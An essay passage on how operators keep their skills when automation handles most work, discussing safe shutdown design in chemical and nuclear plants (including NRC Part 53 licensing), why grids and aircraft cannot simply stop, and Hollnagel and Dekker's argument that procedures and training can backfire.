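Operators may not need practice or testing for takeovers that a designer can eliminate. Bainbridge wanted plants to shut themselves down where this was simple and cheap, and some chemical plants already do. Strobhar told Chemical Processing that automation in parts of the batch industry has become so complex that companies accept operators can't run the process by hand if the automation fails.

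A batch plant makes its product one load at a time, so it can often finish or hold the current step and wait for repairs, though the company might lose that load. Some steps can't simply be held, such as a reaction that gives off heat and needs continuous cooling, so the designer has to provide a safe way to stop them. Once the plant is safe, operators have hours to find out which steps the software completed and whether the material is still usable. They need to understand the process well, but they don't need fast manual skills.

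The case for this approach is weaker in large continuous plants, where a shutdown costs more and the restart is hazardous. Many of these plants have a middle option, because the simple controllers beneath APC can keep working if it fails. The unit then runs less efficiently, but the operator doesn't have to take over every valve at once.

Nuclear regulators have gone further in recognising designs that don't depend on a quick human response. The NRC published the final version of Part 53, a new set of licensing rules, on 30 March 2026. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rules create a category of "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, which meet the safety criteria without relying on any human action to limit an accident. Their operators hold a general licence instead of the individual licences that reactor operators traditionally need. Other plants under Part 53 depend on operators'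 actions and follow separate staffing and training requirements, as eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements—general* sets out.

Operators at a self-reliant plant still have to train and pass examinations. Under eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, the owner proposes how often to re-examine them, subject to NRC approval, and operators who fail cannot return to duty until they pass a retake. The owner must also have a programme to keep operators proficient and familiar with the state of the plant, and to restore their proficiency after a gap. The section sets no minimum number of shifts.

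This flexibility is reasonable if the design works without people. An operator who never has to stop an accident within minutes can respond more slowly. But she still has to notice if someone has left a safety valve in the wrong position after maintenance, and leave the safety system alone when it is working. She may also have to deal with an accident more severe than the designers planned for.

A safe and fairly cheap shutdown also lets an operator be cautious when her tools fail. In Gan and Gan's model, staff with the best automatic checker detected only 21.5 percent of errors when it first failed. With no extra skill, they would detect 50.6 percent if the organisation let the false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 percent. A reactor crew without its diagnostic software could likewise shut down on weaker evidence than usual. It might lose a couple of days' production unnecessarily, but that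 is often better than having to diagnose an unfamiliar fault in a hurry.

### Why a grid or an aircraft cannot simply stop

Acting on a false alarm does much more harm on a power grid, because a cautious operator may cut off a city that was in no danger. Shutting down the whole grid would cause the blackout the operator is trying to prevent, and restoring supply might then take most of a day.

Shutdowns that protect individual power stations can make a grid failure worse. In the Iberian blackout, each wind or solar plant that disconnected to protect itself pushed the voltage higher for the plants still connected. A designer looking at one plant could reasonably call its response safe, so somebody also has to test how hundreds of these responses interact.

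Grid companies can still remove the need for the fastest takeovers. For example, the automatic voltage control that the Iberian panel recommended would act in the seconds when operators could do nothing. With measures like this, operators would still make the slower decisions beforehand and restore power afterwards, so training should concentrate on those tasks. These measures also make blackouts rarer, so fewer operators will ever have taken part in a restoration.

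An aircraft in flight can't stop either. If the autopilot disconnects over the ocean, someone or something has to fly the aircraft until it reaches a runway, perhaps hours later. But a designer could make the handover less abrupt. Air France 447 was cruising steadily when its airspeed readings failed. Automation that held roughly the same attitude and engine power for a minute, using instruments that still worked, might have given the pilots time to recognise the fault before they touched the controls.

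That design would need careful testing, because holding a steady attitude could be wrong in a climb, in severe turbulence or with a second failed sensor. It would also give pilots even less practice at handling sudden disconnections. It makes sense where the extra minute is worth more than that practice, which is probably true of a rare fault at high altitude.

### When the remedies add to the problem

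Practice rules, written procedures and protective automation are all intended to make operators' performance more predictable. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that this can worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Managers and designers work from an idea of how people do a job, which always differs from how they actually do it because conditions change and nobody can foresee every case. The system works because people adapt to make up for the difference. Training them to do only what the designer expected weakens their ability to adapt, while each new procedure or device creates more situations that require it.

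Hollnagel and Dekker describe anaesthetists who received a new system for monitoring patients during heart operations. Its standard displays did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before every operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label each channel, reset the sensors and call up a particular window, which staff came to call the "normal" screen. The new equipment added work that its designers had not planned, and it was useful only because people worked around its defects.

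Procedures can fail in the same way. If a situation differs from the one their writers imagined, following the steps exactly may be more dangerous than departing from them. Three Mile Island is a good example because the operators were applying a rule from their training, so stricter compliance would not have helped them.

An automated system accepts only the inputs its designers provided for, so operators have to interpret its output as the designers expected and respond in a form it accepts. Hollnagel and Dekker also reject the assumption that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the job. Skill decay is a good example of why that assumption fails, because automating the response to easy faults also changes how well people handle hard ones.

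The article relies on concepts and selected cases. It does not compare plants that train more with plants that train less, so it can't show how often these remedies backfire. Experimental evidence is against a general conclusion that practice does harm. In the Bochum experiments, for example, practice clearly reduced mistakes.

One of Hollnagel and Dekker's cases also supports more training. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training for the 737 MAX, and did not tell them about software that could push the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed. Hollnagel and Dekker say that Boeing's approach denied pilots the chance to extend their abilities to meet the danger. They distinguish training that restricts people to what a job requires from training that stretches what they can do. Their objection is strong only against the first kind.

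The ability to adapt also depends on skill. The Qantas crew in 2010 could judge whether each procedure suited their damaged aircraft because they knew its systems and had time to think. An operator who has forgotten how her plant behaves will struggle to tell when a procedure is wrong. And when a failure takes seconds, as in the last stage of the Iberian collapse, even adaptable people can't act fast enough to replace an automatic response.

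The objection should still change how companies run drills. If an instructor marks an operator down for leaving a procedure that did not fit the fault, she learns to do the wrong thing on shift. Instructors could instead judge whether she kept the plant safe and can explain her choice. The NRC has moved somewhat in this direction by tying the grading of mistakes in operating tests more closely to their importance for safety.

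Hollnagel and Dekker also recommend asking workers what gets in their way, including "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do" to make the system work. An instructor could ask this after every drill. If three crews in a row say they could not tell which step the procedure software was waiting for, the company should probably fix the display before scheduling more practice.
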